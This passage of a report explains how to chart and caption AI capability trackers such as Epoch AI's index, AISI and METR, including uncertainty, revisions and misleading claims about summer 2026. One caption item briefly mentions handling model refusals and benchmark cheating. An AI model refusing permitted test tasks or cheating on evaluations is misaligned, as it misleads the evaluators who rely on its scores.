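Intervals around every point would make a chart of more than 200 models unreadable. The chart needs them only for the record-setters and the best new model of each period, and the other intervals can go in the data table. The table needs intervals too because, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *How to communicate uncertainty in statistics* explains, many users go straight to the tables and never see the notes about uncertainty elsewhere.

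Chart labels should have no more digits than the data can support. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 all score 162 when rounded to whole points, which fairly reflects how little separates them. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, as when 161.4 and 161.6 become 161 and 162, so the downloadable file should keep the decimals.

The range of the vertical axis affects how serious a decline looks. The 0.89 points between Fable 5 and Opus 5 take up 2% of the height of an axis from 120 to 165, but 45% of one from 161 to 163. The ECI has no meaningful zero, so the axis doesn't need to start there, but it should cover several years of scores.

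The start date matters as much. A chart of the best new model each month from June to August 2026 shows only decline. A chart that starts in January and includes the running maximum also shows the record rising by 7.41 points, from 155.07 to 162.48. The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), written for producers of UK official statistics, suggests comparing a new figure with those for the previous period and the same period a year earlier, and with a longer series. The best new score in August 2026 was 4.47 points below July's but 7.12 points above August 2025's.

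If the test changes, the line should break at that date and a new one should start, with a note beside the break. The Government Statistical Service advises putting such notes at the point on the chart where the problem occurs, and keeping essential warnings out of footnotes and appendices.

### What the caption should state

- **The frontier rule.** "Frontier performance" could mean any of the three maximums. AISI settles this in five words: "step lines show best-so-far models".
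- **The eligible models and known omissions.** Readers need these to tell a lack of progress from a lack of testing. Costa froze a dataset of 62 AI systems on 12 August 2026 and listed four earlier systems that were missing, so that nobody would mistake it for a complete record.
- **The length of the periods and the date of the data.** Both can create or remove a decline, especially if the last period is incomplete.
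- **The dating rule.** AISI dates each model by its first release, even where it tested a later version. For some models from before 2025, this puts a better score at too early a date, which makes progress look slower than it was.
- **The test version and settings.** These include the exact model version, reasoning effort, tools, agent software and computation budget.
- **The treatment of refusals and cheating.** For Fable 5, the choice between counting refusals as failures and using a backup model's answers moved one science score by almost 38 percentage points.
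- **The age of the record.** A flat line at the right-hand edge of a chart is easy to overlook, and its length is hard to read.

Researchers often leave out the test settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the tests. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for such papers. A tracker that tests all its models in the same way can cover most of these details once, in a linked protocol, and list only the exceptions beside the chart.

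### How three trackers compare

| | Epoch AI | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier rule | Line through models that were "SOTA on release" | Best-so-far step line | None stated on the chart page |
| Models below the record | Named, with the label "Other release" | Not named | Named |
| Uncertainty | 90% intervals | Standard errors, where relevant | 95% intervals |
| Coverage | Models with enough usable benchmark scores | May lack very recent models | Names some recent models it has not measured |
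| Data | Full table to download | Aggregated results | Raw data and analysis code |
| Revisions | States the date of the data | First edition | Dated log, with the old version still on display |

Epoch AI comes closest to the full standard. Its table gives a date, score and label for every model, and an interval for all but the two that define the scale. Readers can therefore calculate the running and current-period maximums, but not the available-model maximum, because the table doesn't record when people could use each model.

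AISI leaves out model and company names because it wants to show trends, not compare products. This is reasonable for its purpose, but outsiders can't check which model holds a record or whether anyone can still use it.

METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. Measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a flat stretch may mean only that METR hasn't finished testing the newest ones. An accurate caption for that stretch would say that no *measured* model had set a record.

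### Official guidance on revisions

Statistical offices expect to revise their figures. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) considers major improvements to the national accounts impossible without revisions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, distinguishes three kinds of revision, and each has a close equivalent among AI trackers.

| Kind of revision | Usual reason | Equivalent in AI tracking |
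|---|---|---|
| Routine | New source data arrive | Epoch AI refits the ECI with new results |
| Major | Definitions or methods change | METR replaces Time Horizon 1.0 with 1.1 |
| Unscheduled | Someone finds an error | METR corrects its curve fitting in March 2026 |

Eurostat announces major revisions in advance and, if possible, tells users how large the effect is likely to be. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) similarly requires producers to be clear about the nature and scale of each revision, warn users before changing methods, provide a consistent back series where possible, and keep old statistics publicly available. These rules bind producers of UK official statistics, but any organization can adopt the Code's principles voluntarily. Separate standards cover how public bodies, which seem to include AISI, use research in public. They prohibit cherry-picking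 figures or presenting them with too much certainty.

By this standard, METR's log entry for 3 March 2026 is too brief. It reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", which describes the change but not its size. METR explained the size of the effect in a separate note. It could have added to the log that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the record, had dropped from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

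A large revision also affects what people have already written. *Managing data changes for comparison over time*, a New Zealand government toolkit, recommends publishing a consistent back series, an analysis of how the old and new series differ, and an explanation of the effect on earlier commentary. After METR's correction, for example, articles that called Opus 4.6 the record-holder were still right about that, but their figure of 14.5 hours was no longer correct.

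The Welsh Government's *Statistics and research* policy is to publish a full time series with each release where appropriate, because users who piece one together from successive releases can make errors. On the ECI, someone who combined Opus 5's early score of 159 with Fable 5's September score would get a gap of about 3.5 points instead of 0.89.

Trackers should also keep every vintage. *Topic 4 Revisions Analysis*, a set of course notes, describes how statisticians line up vintages in a "real-time dataset", which shows how the estimate for each date changed over time. For figures such as time horizons, the notes express a revision in relative terms:

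revision = (later estimate − earlier estimate) / later estimate

For Opus 4.6, dividing the change by the later estimate gives (12 − 14.5) / 12, or about −21%. Dividing by the earlier estimate gives the more familiar −17%, so the denominator should be stated. Percentage changes don't make sense for the ECI because its zero is arbitrary, so ECI revisions should be given in points.

AI trackers can't follow all this guidance. A consistent back series may require retesting models that no longer exist, and few trackers have the staff of a statistical office. The official rules allow for this with phrases such as "where possible". If a tracker can't retest or reliably convert the old scores, it should show the two versions as separate lines.

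### A worked example: April to August 2026

This table applies the standard to Epoch AI's September data.

| Month | New models | Best new model | Score (90% interval) | Running maximum | Best available to the public at month's end | Age of record at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 13 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 (158.95 to 164.88) | 161.71 | 161.71 | 7 days |
| May | 4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.73 (155.63 to 159.77) | 161.71 | 161.71 | 38 days |
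| June | 7 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 (159.33 to 165.76) | 162.48 | 161.71 | 21 days |
| July | 12 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 (158.91 to 164.69) | 162.48 | 162.48 | 52 days |
| August | 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 (155.17 to 159.63) | 162.48 | 162.48 | 83 days |

A suitable caption would be:

*Highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, April to August 2026. "Best new model" covers releases in that month only. "Running maximum" covers all models in the data released by the end of the month, including those since withdrawn. Release dates are Epoch AI's, and the newest is 13 August. Scores combine many benchmarks, which testers did not all run with the same settings. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable from 13 to 30 June, and the table assumes that it performed equally well after its return. Data accessed on 1 September 2026; later updates may change any score.*

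The Government Statistical Service gives a useful model for the text that goes with such a table. It quotes a report on road accidents that separates what readers can conclude from what they can't. Total casualties had fallen by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in deaths was small enough to be natural variation. For the ECI data, these three sentences are accurate:

- "By 1 September, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten the record that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June."
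- "Claude Opus 5, the best new model in July, scored 0.89 points below Fable 5, which is well within the margin of error."
- "The best new model in August scored lower than July's, but all five developers that released a model that month beat their own previous best."

The following three are misleading, although each has some basis in the table.

The claim that "AI got worse in the third quarter" generalizes from a small difference between two new models to the whole technology. The table doesn't show that any existing model lost ability, and Fable 5 was available again from the first day of the quarter. The quarter also had a month left.

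"Progress continued without interruption" relies on a line that can't fall, and it hides the 84 days without a record.

"The frontier fell by more than five points over the summer" gives the correct difference between June's best new model and August's. But it omits the rule for choosing models, and most readers would take "the frontier" to mean the best AI in existence, whose score didn't change.

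### Choosing the words

Three common statements need different evidence.

| Statement | What must be true | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "There was no new record" | No eligible model beat the running maximum by the stated date | True on the ECI from 10 June to 1 September |
| "The newer model scored lower" | Two named models have comparable scores, and the later one's is lower | True of Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the ECI |
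| "Capability was lost" | A named group can no longer get results that it could get before | Not established by the ECI, but supported by one coding test |

The first statement should name the data as well as the date, because a model may have set a record in other data. It is also weaker than "progress has stalled", which requires comparing the time since the last record with how long records usually last.

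The second should include the size of the difference and whether it is within the margin of error. Writers should also distinguish "the newest model" from "the best new model", since the two are often different and only "the best new model" describes a current-period maximum. In the September table, the newest models were Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, not Opus 5.

The third requires evidence about access or about the same model over time, which a lower score for a new release doesn't provide. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, the best ECI score among publicly available models fell too little to show a real loss. But the best score on the coding test APEX-SWE fell by about 20 percentage points, so it was accurate to say the public had temporarily lost some coding capability. "Got worse" should describe only a model or service that scores lower when someone repeats the same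 test, as Fable 5 did on APEX-SWE after its return.
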